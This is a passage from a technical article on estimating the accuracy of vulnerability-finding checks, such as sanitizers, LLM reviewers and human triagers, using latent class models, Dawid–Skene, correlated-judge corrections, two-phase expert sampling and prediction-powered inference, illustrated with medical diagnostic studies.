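Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. In a separate group of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%. The close match is good support for the method, but the conditions were unusually favourable because both tests were accurate and the two populations were very different.

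The method becomes unreliable when the populations have similar shares of real findings. If 55% of the second batch were real, the differences in the table would shrink to 3.5 and 3 points, and sampling error could easily exceed them. Splitting one batch at random does not work, because both halves would contain the same share of real findings.

For vulnerability findings, the two populations could be the output of a strong and a weak finder, or findings from two codebases. But the checks' error rates may then differ between the populations, because the mix of flaws changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another.

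### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Solving by hand is impractical with many checks, or when sampling error means that no exact solution exists. The usual method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They used it on five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. For vulnerability findings it works like this:

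1. Give each finding a starting probability of being real, such as 1 if most checks confirmed it and 0 otherwise.
2. Estimate p as the average of these probabilities.
3. Estimate each check's sensitivity by adding up the probabilities of the findings it confirmed and dividing by the total for all findings. Estimate specificity in the same way from the probabilities of being false, using the findings it rejected.
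4. Use the new estimates to recalculate each finding's probability of being real.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 4 applies Bayes' rule. The odds that a finding is real start at p / (1 − p). Each confirmation multiplies them by Se / (1 − Sp), and each rejection by (1 − Se) / Sp.

In the example, starting from the majority verdict gives first estimates of 0.74, 0.58 and 0.70 for J. These are too high because each check's own verdict counts toward the majority it is compared with. A second pass gives 0.70, 0.53 and 0.64. Further passes of the procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", approach the true values of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.60.

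That holds for reaching a maximum of the likelihood, but not always for reaching the highest one. Parisi and colleagues point out that the algorithm often stops at a local maximum and that a majority vote can be a poor starting point. Evaluators should run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

At the true values, the model assigns these probabilities:

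| Sanitizer | LLM reviewer | Triager | Findings | Probability real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms | Confirms | Confirms | 3,488 | 99% |
| Confirms | Rejects | Confirms | 432 | 89% |
| Confirms | Confirms | Rejects | 992 | 87% |
| Rejects | Confirms | Confirms | 1,152 | 75% |
| Confirms | Rejects | Rejects | 288 | 33% |
| Rejects | Rejects | Confirms | 528 | 18% |
| Rejects | Confirms | Rejects | 1,368 | 16% |
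| Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 1,752 | 1% |

For the fourth row, the odds start at 1.5. The sanitizer's rejection multiplies them by 0.22, the LLM reviewer's confirmation by 2.25 and the triager's confirmation by 4, giving odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

The algorithm will also produce an answer when the data can't determine one. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to labels from only two language models, using starting values from 400 human annotations and a prior that assumed the models were mostly accurate. With two raters and one population, such choices help determine the answer as well as how quickly the algorithm reaches it.

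The same model can handle unresolved verdicts, since Dawid and Skene allowed for more than two categories. If each of three checks can confirm, reject or leave a finding unresolved, the model has 13 unknowns and the data provide 26 free proportions.

### Majority votes

Taking the majority verdict of the three checks would be simpler, and it works fairly well in the example. The majority confirms 6,064 findings, of which 496 are false, and rejects 3,936, of which 432 are real. Its sensitivity is 93% and its specificity is 88%, so it has a higher J than any single check.

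Under the model, the findings that are more likely real than false are the same ones that a majority of the checks confirm, but only because a large enough share of the findings are real. If only 20% of a weaker finder's findings were real, the starting odds would be 0.25 instead of 1.5. A finding that the sanitizer rejected and the other two checks confirmed would then have a 33% chance of being real, although the majority would still confirm it.

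Majority voting also assumes more about the checks than a latent class model does, which needs only a positive J. Zhang and Martinez explain that majority voting recovers the truth only if the checks are right more often than not on both real and false items. The smallest language model they tested accepted 79% of wrong answers, but its J was still slightly above zero.

The majority verdict is less suitable for measuring the checks themselves, because it makes them look too accurate. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. If the majority opinion is taken as the truth, the readers missed 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8% of cases. The latent class model put these rates at 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%. Only about 5% of the men had the condition, so the model's estimates have standard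 errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, but one would expect the majority standard to give lower miss rates because each reader's own vote helps set it.

### Composite reference standards

A composite reference standard combines several checks by a rule fixed in advance. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe the common rules. The "and" rule requires every check to confirm, and the "or" rule requires only one. In the example they perform as follows:

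| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer and triager | 64% | 98% | 39% |
| Sanitizer or triager | 96% | 72% | 69% |
| Majority of all three | 93% | 88% | 61% |

True precision is 60%. The majority comes close only because its errors nearly cancel for this mix of findings.

A composite used to measure one of the checks must leave that check out, or the check will partly be measured against itself. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call this incorporation bias. Even with the check left out, the estimates can be wrong. The LLM reviewer has a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 60%, but it appears to have 82% and 56% when measured against the "or" rule, and 89% and 42% against the "and" rule.

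Anyone can apply a composite standard's rule and see why it confirmed a particular finding, and the verdict doesn't change when new data arrive. Such a standard is a sensible way to define a harness, provided the evaluator treats it as another check with its own error rates.

Sending the triager only the findings on which the sanitizer and the LLM reviewer disagree reduces its work in the example from 10,000 findings to 3,240. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that it is generally not recommended because it gives biased estimates. The final verdicts here match those of the majority vote, since the other two checks already form a majority on every finding the triager doesn't see.

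Funnels make error rates harder to estimate. If the LLM reviewer gets only the findings the sanitizer confirms, and the triager gets only those both confirm, there are still seven unknowns but only three free proportions from which to estimate them. Walter and Irwig note that each check added to such a sequence brings two more unknowns but only one more piece of data. A team that uses a funnel in daily work can solve this by sending a random sample of findings through all three checks, whatever the earlier verdicts.

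### How the model changed the accuracy of tests for melioidosis

Doctors treat culture, which means growing the bacterium from a patient's sample, as the gold standard for diagnosing the bacterial infection melioidosis. A positive culture is convincing evidence of infection, just as a working exploit is convincing evidence of a vulnerability, but a negative culture is much weaker evidence that the patient is uninfected.

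Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, reanalysed results from 320 patients in Thailand. Each patient had a culture and four antibody tests, including ELISA. The researchers fixed the specificity of culture at 100% and used a latent class model to estimate everything else.

| | Culture taken as the truth | Latent class model |
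|---|---|---|
| Patients with melioidosis | 37% | 62% |
| Sensitivity of culture | 100% | 60% |
| Sensitivity of ELISA | 82% | 76% |
| Specificity of ELISA | 73% | 98% |

So most of ELISA's apparent false alarms were probably infections that culture had missed. Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013) say in *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* that researchers had wrongly discarded the test because its measured specificity was low.

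The simplest model, which assumed that all five tests were independent, did not fit the data. It predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five, but 69 did. Limmathurotsakul and colleagues then allowed the antibody tests to agree with one another more often among infected patients. This model fitted well and produced the figures above. The main conclusions hardly depended on this choice, since the simpler model had estimated the sensitivity of culture at 61%.

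Lim and colleagues also compared the result with the patients' medical records. About 48% of patients had definite or probable melioidosis, or 74% when possible cases are included. The model's 62% falls inside that range, but so would many other estimates. They then reran the analysis with culture and two antibody tests at a time and obtained prevalences from 53% to 64%. These reruns used the same patients, so they show that the result is stable but do not confirm it independently. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* adds that the original analysis never allowed for dependence between tests in both infected and uninfected patients at the same time.

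### What the model assumes

For vulnerability findings, the three-check model relies on these assumptions:

- Every check is trying to detect the same thing. A sanitizer detects memory errors, while a triager may be judging whether a flaw matters to the project. If their targets differ, the model's "real" group may not match the evaluator's definition of a vulnerability.
- Each finding is either real or false, and separate findings don't influence one another. Ten reports of the same root cause count as much less than ten pieces of evidence.
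- Every finding goes through every check, or the evaluator chooses at random which ones do.
- All three J values differ from zero, and the evaluator knows the sign of at least one.
- Each check has one sensitivity and one specificity for the whole population. In the Hui–Walter design, these must also be the same in both populations.
- Once the truth about a finding is fixed, the checks err independently.

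The last assumption is the hardest to defend when two checks use language models, and *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that dropping it entirely leaves only a range of possible answers. Results from three checks cannot reliably reveal whether the assumption fails, because the model has seven unknowns and the data provide seven free proportions, so the model can usually match the data exactly whether or not the checks are independent.

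## When the checks make the same mistakes

A latent class model that assumes conditional independence attributes every agreement between checks to whether the finding is real. When the checks agree because they share a mistake, that assumption fails, and the model counts the shared mistake as evidence that the checks are accurate.

### How checks come to share errors

The language model that reviews a vulnerability finding is often the same one that produced it, or a closely related one. The two can then make the same false assumption, as happened when ten agents endorsed Agarwal's nonexistent OpenSSL flaw.

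Reviewers also usually read the finder's report before the code. A confident, detailed report can mislead an LLM reviewer and a human triager in the same way, even if they would have made different mistakes starting from the code alone.

Harnesses that run code can make the same mistakes when they share a build or a detection tool. If two harnesses use the same build and its driver passes an impossible buffer size, both will report the same false crash. If two harnesses use AddressSanitizer, both will miss an overflow that jumps over its red zones.

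Checks can err together even when they have nothing in common, because some findings are harder to judge than others. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) gives medical examples of shared errors. Several tests may miss the same mild infections, and an unrelated illness may trigger false positives on two tests that work in similar ways.

Suppose two checks each confirm 90% of real memory flaws and 30% of real logic flaws, and their errors are independent within each type of flaw. If the real findings are half memory flaws and half logic flaws, each check has a sensitivity of 60%. If their errors were independent across all real findings, 36% of those findings would pass both checks, but 45% do.

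### One reviewer entered twice

Suppose 60% of a model's findings are real. An LLM reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70, and a sanitizer has 0.70 and 0.95. The evaluator needs three checks, so they run the reviewer again, and it repeats its verdict on every finding. For 10,000 findings, the results are:

| Reviewer, both runs | Sanitizer | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
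| Confirms | Confirms | 3,360 | 60 | 3,420 |
| Confirms | Rejects | 1,440 | 1,140 | 2,580 |
| Rejects | Confirms | 840 | 140 | 980 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 360 | 2,660 | 3,020 |

The evaluator sees only the last column. The two runs never disagree, and if their errors were independent, this would be possible only for a reviewer that made none. The estimates are therefore:

| | True value | Estimate |
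|---|---|---|
| Reviewer (Se / Sp) | 0.80 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Sanitizer (Se / Sp) | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.57 / 0.755 |
| Precision of the finder | 60% | 60% |

The "latent class" is now the reviewer's verdict, so the sanitizer's estimated sensitivity is the share of the reviewer's confirmations that it also confirmed (3,420/6,000), and its estimated specificity is the share of the reviewer's rejections that it also rejected (3,020/4,000). The 980 findings that only the sanitizer confirmed count as false alarms, although 840 of them are real vulnerabilities.

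The precision estimate is correct only because the reviewer's 1,200 wrong confirmations and 1,200 wrong rejections cancel out. If 20% of a weaker finder's findings were real, the reviewer would confirm 40% of all its findings, and the model's precision estimate would be 40%.

Collecting more findings would not expose the error, because the wrong estimates reproduce the counts exactly. Error rates of exactly zero should make an evaluator suspicious, but partial copying produces estimates that are less obviously wrong. If the two runs' verdicts had a correlation of 0.5 among real findings and 0.5 among false ones, the reviewer would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.87, and the sanitizer would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.61 and a specificity of 0.80.

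### Ten ratings from one model

Zhang and Martinez measured how much independent information repeated ratings provide. They asked seven open-weight language models whether each of 250 human-labelled answers to reasoning questions was correct. Each model rated every answer ten times with each of three prompt versions, for a total of 52,500 judgments. The task did not involve security, so the figures may differ for vulnerability reviewers.

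For N ratings of each item, the effective number of independent ratings is:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, given the item's true label. On the balanced part of the benchmark, where half of the answers were correct, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings therefore carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Adding ratings barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent ratings can never exceed 1/ρ. Under the benchmark's own prompt, going from ten to twenty ratings would raise that number from 1.116 to 1.123 for the model whose ratings were most correlated.

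Zhang and Martinez then fitted a standard latent class model to each of 42 combinations of language model, prompt and benchmark part. In all 42, the latent class model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate (one minus specificity) excluded the value from the human labels, and the model overestimated J, by a median of 0.31. Most answers had received nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no" ratings, and a model that assumes independence can fit this pattern only with very low error rates.

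*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise warns that agreement between repeated samples from one prompt measures how random the model's output is. Measuring how often the judge is wrong requires trusted labels.

### The beta-binomial model

Zhang and Martinez address this by giving each item its own probability of acceptance, instead of one probability for all correct answers and another for all incorrect ones. They draw these probabilities from a beta distribution. For vulnerability findings, the distribution's mean would be the reviewer's sensitivity for real findings and one minus the reviewer's specificity for false ones. The only new parameter, ρ, controls how widely the probabilities spread. When ρ is high, most of them are near 0 or 1, so ten identical ratings of an item are no longer strong evidence of accuracy.

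When ρ is unknown, the method needs at least five ratings per item. Zhang and Martinez prove that with four, two different answers can predict the same data.

On the balanced part of the benchmark, the new 95% intervals contained the value based on human labels about 90% of the time, both for the share of correct answers and for the false acceptance rate. But the false acceptance intervals averaged 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 for the standard model. The wider intervals reflect the uncertainty better, though an evaluator can learn little about the reviewer from them.

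On the harder part, coverage for false acceptance was only 57%. Seven of the nine misses came from settings in which J was zero or negative, where no method can find the right direction without labels.

The method also performs poorly when ρ is close to one, because ten ratings then provide little more information than a single rating. In simulations with ρ at 0.75 and ten ratings per item, it underestimated a combined error rate of 0.25 by 0.10, and the intervals contained the true value only 56% of the time. Four of the seven language models had a ρ above 0.75 under the benchmark's own prompt. Collecting more ratings from the same reviewer is therefore a poor substitute for adding a different check.

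### Three hearing tests with known answers

*Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) applied the standard model to three hearing tests on 666 subjects. Each subject also had a gold-standard result to check the estimates against.

| | Latent class estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| Test 1 (Se / Sp) | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.66 / 0.60 |
| Test 2 (Se / Sp) | 0.76 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
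| Test 3 (Se / Sp) | 0.90 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.46 |

All three tests were poor, with J values between 0.21 and 0.27, but the model estimated values between 0.59 and 0.71. Its probabilities for individual subjects were also far too extreme. It estimated a less than 1% chance of impairment for the 162 subjects who were negative on all three tests, but 23% of them were impaired. For the 207 who were positive on all three, it estimated a 99% chance, but only 63% were impaired.

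Pepe and Janes needed the gold standard to show that the independence assumption failed. They also object that the method estimates how well a test detects a condition nobody has defined. In the duplicated-reviewer example, "real" likewise came to mean "confirmed by the reviewer".

Their working paper concludes that one "cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis as being scientific". The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), is milder and asks researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence by clearly defining the disease and using knowledge of how the tests produce their results.

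### Different models that fit equally well

With four or more checks, an analyst can model the dependence between them but must still choose its form. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong choice can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not show which choice is right. Koukounari and colleagues describe this difficulty for ten or fewer tests, and almost any realistic set of vulnerability checks is that small.

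Three checks are enough to show the problem. Take the weaker finder, with 20% of its findings real, and have two LLM reviewers and the sanitizer judge them. The reviewers each have the same error rates as before, and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 among real findings and among false ones. An evaluator who doesn't know this correlation could assume any of these values:

| Assumed correlation | Precision of the finder | Each reviewer (Se / Sp) | Sanitizer (Se / Sp) |
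|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.37 / 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 31% | 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.42 / 0.93 |
| 0.40 | 27% | 0.85 / 0.76 | 0.50 / 0.94 |
| 0.50 (true) | 20% | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.95 |
| 0.54 | 15% | 0.77 / 0.66 | 1.00 / 0.96 |

Every row predicts the same verdicts, apart from rounding, so no test of fit can distinguish the rows. Higher correlations are impossible because they would require the sanitizer's sensitivity to exceed 100%. If the evaluator knows only that the correlation isn't negative, the data are consistent with any precision between 15% and 34%.

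Agreement between statistical models is not much reassurance either. Koukounari and colleagues simulated studies of 250 people, 8% of them infected, in which a hidden trait influenced the results of all five tests. They fitted one model that assumed the tests were independent and two that allowed for dependence. All three gave similar estimates, but these could be far from the truth. Estimated prevalence was 12% in one simulated study and 38% in another.

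Adding populations, here batches of findings, does not solve the problem. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists conditional independence among the assumptions of the Hui–Walter design. Each batch mixes the pattern of check results for real findings with the pattern for false ones. More batches provide more mixtures of the same two patterns, but the patterns can't be recovered from them without independence or some other restriction.

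### Adding dependence to the model

Vacek's 1985 paper was an early warning about the bias from ignoring dependence. As Fanshawe and colleagues explain, Vacek also introduced a way to allow for it by adding a covariance term d. For two checks:

P(both confirm, given real) = Se₁ × Se₂ + d

A second term does the same for false findings. The checks' sensitivities limit how large d can be. If both are 0.80, the checks can both confirm at most 80% of real findings, so d cannot exceed 0.80 − 0.64, or 0.16.

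Fanshawe and colleagues give an example in which repeating a stool test for bowel cancer did not increase sensitivity. The first test detected nine of ten cancers. If the two tests' errors had been independent, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive should have raised sensitivity from 90% to 99%. It stayed at 90% because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but a harness that wrongly rejects a real vulnerability could likewise reject it again when rerun.

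The covariance terms add unknowns that the data may not be able to determine. According to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001), classical methods that allow for dependence need at least four tests. A Bayesian analysis can use fewer, but its result then depends partly on the analyst's prior assumptions. When the covariance is unknown, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result for covariances across the possible range. For the two reviewers, this would mean publishing every row of the table above, not just the one for independence.

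Knowing how the checks work can narrow the choice of model. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, studied five tests for the intestinal bacterium campylobacter in 623 patients. Three of the tests detected it by similar immunological methods. The researchers compared a model with independent errors, one with dependence among all five tests, and one with dependence only among those three. The last model fitted best. It predicted that 40 patients would be positive on every test, while the independent model predicted 34 and the observed number was 41. It still left some agreement within two pairs of tests unexplained.

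By analogy, an evaluator could allow for dependence among LLM reviewers while treating a sanitizer as independent of them. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that analysts should ideally choose the dependence structure in advance, based on how the tests work.

Some researchers are less worried about dependence. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that ignoring it generally causes little bias, even when a shared factor moderately affects the tests, and that adding a covariance term works well when there is bias. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence caused bias, but much less than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard did.

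That advantage shrinks as the correlation between checks rises. It disappears in the duplicated-reviewer example, because the latent class model treats the reviewer as the gold standard. The correlations Zhang and Martinez measured are high enough to justify treating repeated ratings from one language model as a single check.

### Checks that work in different ways

It is safer to prevent shared errors than to model them afterwards. An evaluator can choose a reviewer from a different model family and show it only the code location and the type of flaw, without the finder's argument. A second harness can use its own build and driver, and detect an attack's effect without relying on the first harness's sanitizer.

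Combining similar checks into a composite reference standard does not remove the problem. In *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) warn that a common type of composite is not guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect reference unless every component has perfect specificity and the composite errs independently of the index test. A composite that includes an LLM reviewer from the finder's own model family probably fails both conditions.

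Checks that use different methods do not necessarily make independent errors either. Suppose one check confirms 90% of real memory flaws and 30% of real logic flaws, and the other does the reverse. With equal numbers of each type, they both confirm only 27% of real findings, instead of the 36% expected under independence. The model would tend to underestimate both checks' accuracy. Analysing memory and logic flaws separately would remove the dependence both here and in the earlier example, where the two checks had the same strengths.

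### A subset with trusted labels

If experts establish the truth for some findings, the evaluator doesn't have to rely only on agreement between checks. A National Institutes of Health summary of Albert and Dodd's later work reports that when even a small percentage of cases had gold-standard results, the estimated error rates changed little with the assumed dependence between tests.

Koukounari and colleagues also found that labelling 20% of cases could greatly improve the estimates. In their small studies with 8% prevalence, however, estimated sensitivity could still be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. The labelled fifth of 250 people would include only about four who were infected, too few to provide much information about missed infections.

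Zhang and Martinez labelled 10% of their items. Where J was positive, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12 percentage points to 3. Where J was zero or negative, it fell from 27 points to 4. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose labelled subsets with nearly the same share of correct answers as the full set. The labels also did not help identify which of the remaining answers were correct. For vulnerability findings, a labelled subset could therefore improve an estimate of precision without making the reviewer better at filtering.

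In the example with two correlated reviewers, labelling 200 randomly chosen findings would give a precision of about 20%, with a margin of 6 points either way. That would rule out the 34% from the independence model, though not the 15% in the last row. The labels would also show directly how often the two reviewers make the same mistakes. (A later section explains how to choose which findings to label.)

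Expert labels can contain the shared error they are meant to reveal if the experts start from the finder's report or reproduce the crash on the harness's build. The experts should examine the code before they read the report, and build the software themselves.

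## Auditing a harness with a limited number of expert reviews

A latent class model infers a harness's error rates from how its verdicts agree with other checks, so the result depends on assumptions about how those checks err. An evaluator who can get a few hundred expert reviews can avoid most of these assumptions by choosing at random which findings the experts examine.

### Two-phase sampling

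In two-phase sampling, the evaluator runs the harness on every finding, and experts then review random samples of both the confirmed and the rejected findings. Assume for now that the experts make no mistakes. In the running example, they review 100 findings from each group:

| Harness verdict | Findings | Reviewed | Real among those reviewed | Estimated real in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 590 | 100 | 95 | 561 |
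| Rejected | 410 | 100 | 34 | 139 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 129 | 700 |

The finder's precision is the average of the two shares, weighted by the size of each group:

0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.34 = 0.70

The same counts show that the harness confirmed 561 of an estimated 700 real findings, a sensitivity of about 80%, and rejected 271 of an estimated 300 false ones, a specificity of about 90%.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that a poor grouping makes an estimate of this kind less precise but does not bias it, as long as selection within each group is random. They grouped language models' answers by the confidence the models reported, which was often far too high.

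Let w be a group's share of all findings, r the share of its findings that are real and n the number reviewed. Each group adds w² × r(1 − r) / n to the variance, which is 0.00017 for the confirmed findings and 0.00038 for the rejected ones. Chance variation in how many findings the harness confirms adds 0.00009. Together, these terms give a 95% margin of about 5 percentage points, or 4 if the evaluator cares only about these 1,000 findings. Choi and colleagues also give a cautious bound that doesn't rely on a normal approximation, which is about 10 points here.

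The margins of error are about 5 points for sensitivity and 8 points for specificity. Specificity is less certain because it depends on the five false findings among the 100 confirmed ones. If the experts had found eight false findings instead, specificity would be 85%.

If the experts had reviewed only confirmed findings, precision could be anywhere from 56% (if none of the rejected findings were real) to 97% (if all were). Without random selection, the 200 reviews alone would show only that precision is between 13% and 93%.

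*DepthBenchCAD* (2026), a benchmark for computer-aided design, shows how auditing only passed or only failed results can miss a judge's errors. Two experts reviewed 800 results, some that an automated judge had passed and some that it had failed. For three of the systems tested, every failure the judge reported was genuine, but it had also passed some results that should have failed, so an audit of only the reported failures would have found no errors.

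The evaluator should also finalize the harness before the audit starts. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) states that its guarantees do not hold if someone chooses the procedure after seeing the audit labels. A team that uses the reviews to improve its harness needs a new sample to measure the improved version.

### Dividing the reviews between groups

A group needs more reviews if it is large or contains a mixture of real and false findings. Neyman allocation, the standard rule, makes the number of reviews proportional to w × √(r(1 − r)). In the running example, this gives 80 reviews to the confirmed findings and 120 to the rejected ones.

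| Confirmed reviewed | Rejected reviewed | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | ±4.8 |
| 100 | 100 | ±4.9 |
| 118 | 82 | ±5.1 |
| 180 | 20 | ±8.9 |

The exact split hardly matters here unless it is very lopsided, but it matters more when the groups differ greatly in size. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark, with 200 labels per audit. The typical error was 4.6 points when every confidence group got the same number of labels, 2.5 points when labels were proportional to group size, and 2.4 points with Neyman allocation.

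Neyman allocation requires r, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand. Choi and colleagues suggest a pilot of about 10 reviews per group. They add half a real and half a false finding to each pilot, so that a group whose first 10 findings were all real still gets more reviews. To estimate the total number of real findings in a group, they add the number found in its pilot to an estimate for the rest, based only on the later reviews. Pooling all the reviews could bias the result, because the pilot influenced how many later reviews each group received.

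Some harnesses also score their confidence in each finding. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses such scores to predict where human judgements will vary, but the benefit depended on the judge and the data. In one data set, human judgements did not vary in the five lowest-scoring groups, so moving labels to other groups helped. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes a version without groups that makes each item's chance of review proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance.

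### Separate samples for each type of flaw

In the earlier example with 400 memory findings and 600 logic findings, correcting each type separately left a margin of 22 points, even with 400 labelled findings for calibration. Two-phase sampling does much better with 200 reviews:

| Group | Findings | Share real | Reviews, equal split | Reviews, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, confirmed | 278 | 96% | 50 | 31 |
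| Memory, rejected | 122 | 11% | 50 | 22 |
| Logic, confirmed | 144 | 88% | 50 | 26 |
| Logic, rejected | 456 | 64% | 50 | 121 |
| 95% margin | | | ±7 points | ±5 points |

Most of the reviews go to rejected logic flaws, where the harness's verdict says least about the truth.

Dividing a limited number of reviews among too many groups leaves too few in each. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* used 425 manual reviews to check automated labels for the causes of false positives, with at most five reviews for each combination of tool, cause and language group. Finding no errors in five reviews is still compatible with an error rate of 45% in that group.

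If the evaluator reviews a larger share of some groups than others, the overall error rate needs to be weighted by group size. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined whether the description, patch and software builds in each CyberGym task concern the same flaw. Two runs of a language model agreed on a label for 1,400 tasks. Human reviewers then checked 90 of these, sampling rarer labels at a higher rate, and overturned two, or 2.2% of the sample. Both errors came from a group of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers had checked 25, so the weighted estimate is about 12 errors in the 1,400 tasks, or 0.85%.

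Even the weighted figure could be far too low. The reviewers found no errors in 40 of the 1,134 tasks labelled consistent, but the error rate in that group could still be as high as about 7.5%, or 85 tasks. Ding and Wu therefore don't treat 0.85% as an upper limit.

### Dividing a calibration set by true status

Lee and colleagues give a different allocation rule for Rogan–Gladen calibration sets. It divides the set between real and false findings, where a is apparent precision:

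false findings = real findings × (1/a − 1) × √((1 − Sp) / (1 − Se))

For the running example, the ratio is 0.49, so a set of 200 should have about 134 real and 66 false findings. The margin of the corrected precision is then 8.6 points, compared with 9.3 for 100 of each. The rule is an approximation for accurate harnesses. Choi and colleagues' formula gives 151 and 49, for a margin of 8.5 points.

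As Choi and colleagues point out, the evaluator learns a finding's status only by reviewing it, so filling a quota can take extra reviews. In the running example, experts would have to review about 220 random findings to collect 66 false ones. For a finder with 1% precision, collecting 50 real findings would take about 5,000 reviews. The rule is most useful when the status is known beforehand, as with published vulnerabilities and patched software.

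### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines a small expert-reviewed sample with many harness verdicts. It uses the sample to estimate the verdicts' average error. Suppose experts review 200 findings drawn at random from all 1,000, regardless of verdict. The harness confirmed 118 of the 200, and the experts judge 140 to be real. Apparent precision in the sample is therefore 11 points too low, and adding 11 points to the overall 59% gives an estimate of 70%.

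PPI++, the variant that Fiedler tested, starts from the expert labels and adjusts them using the verdicts:

precision = share real in the sample + weight × (share confirmed overall − share confirmed in the sample)

The best weight here is 0.61, the share of confirmed findings that are real (95%) minus the share of rejected findings that are real (34%). If the sample contained 124 confirmed findings instead of 118, it would probably also contain too many real ones, perhaps 144. The estimate would then be 0.72 + 0.61 × (0.59 − 0.62), which is again 70%.

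Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise in large samples as estimating the share of real findings separately for each verdict, which is the two-phase calculation. They also prove that no standard estimator can do better with the same data. With 200 random reviews of the 1,000 findings, the margins are:

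| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expert reviews alone | ±6.4 |
| Plain PPI | ±6.5 |
| PPI++ or the two-phase calculation | ±5.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on the same reviews | ±8.8 |

Plain PPI is no better than ignoring the harness in this example because it gives every verdict full weight. Dividing by J makes the Rogan–Gladen correction do worse. Chen and colleagues prove that its variance is always larger than that of plain PPI when the calibration findings are a random sample and the harness is imperfect but better than chance.

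Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on real data, using two language models as judges to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. They had human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The judges' estimated J values ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for the share of comparisons won were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

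The two-phase calculation tolerates a poor harness as well as PPI++ does. As J approaches zero, both estimates approach the one from the expert reviews alone.

With very few labels, another option is to restrict the harness's error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the range from the labelled items. The restriction reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when combined with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence. But a wrong range can bias the estimate, and the paper's analysis of fixed error rates shows that more data would not remove such a bias.

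### When the labels come from other findings

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the experts labelled findings from a different finder. Suppose an evaluator reuses the labels from the running example for a weaker finder with 20% precision. The harness has the same sensitivity and specificity as before, so it confirms 24% of the findings.

| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate (truth: 20%) |
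|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 20% |
| Plain PPI | Average gap between verdict and truth | 35% |
| Two-phase calculation or PPI++ | Share real among confirmed and among rejected findings | 49% |

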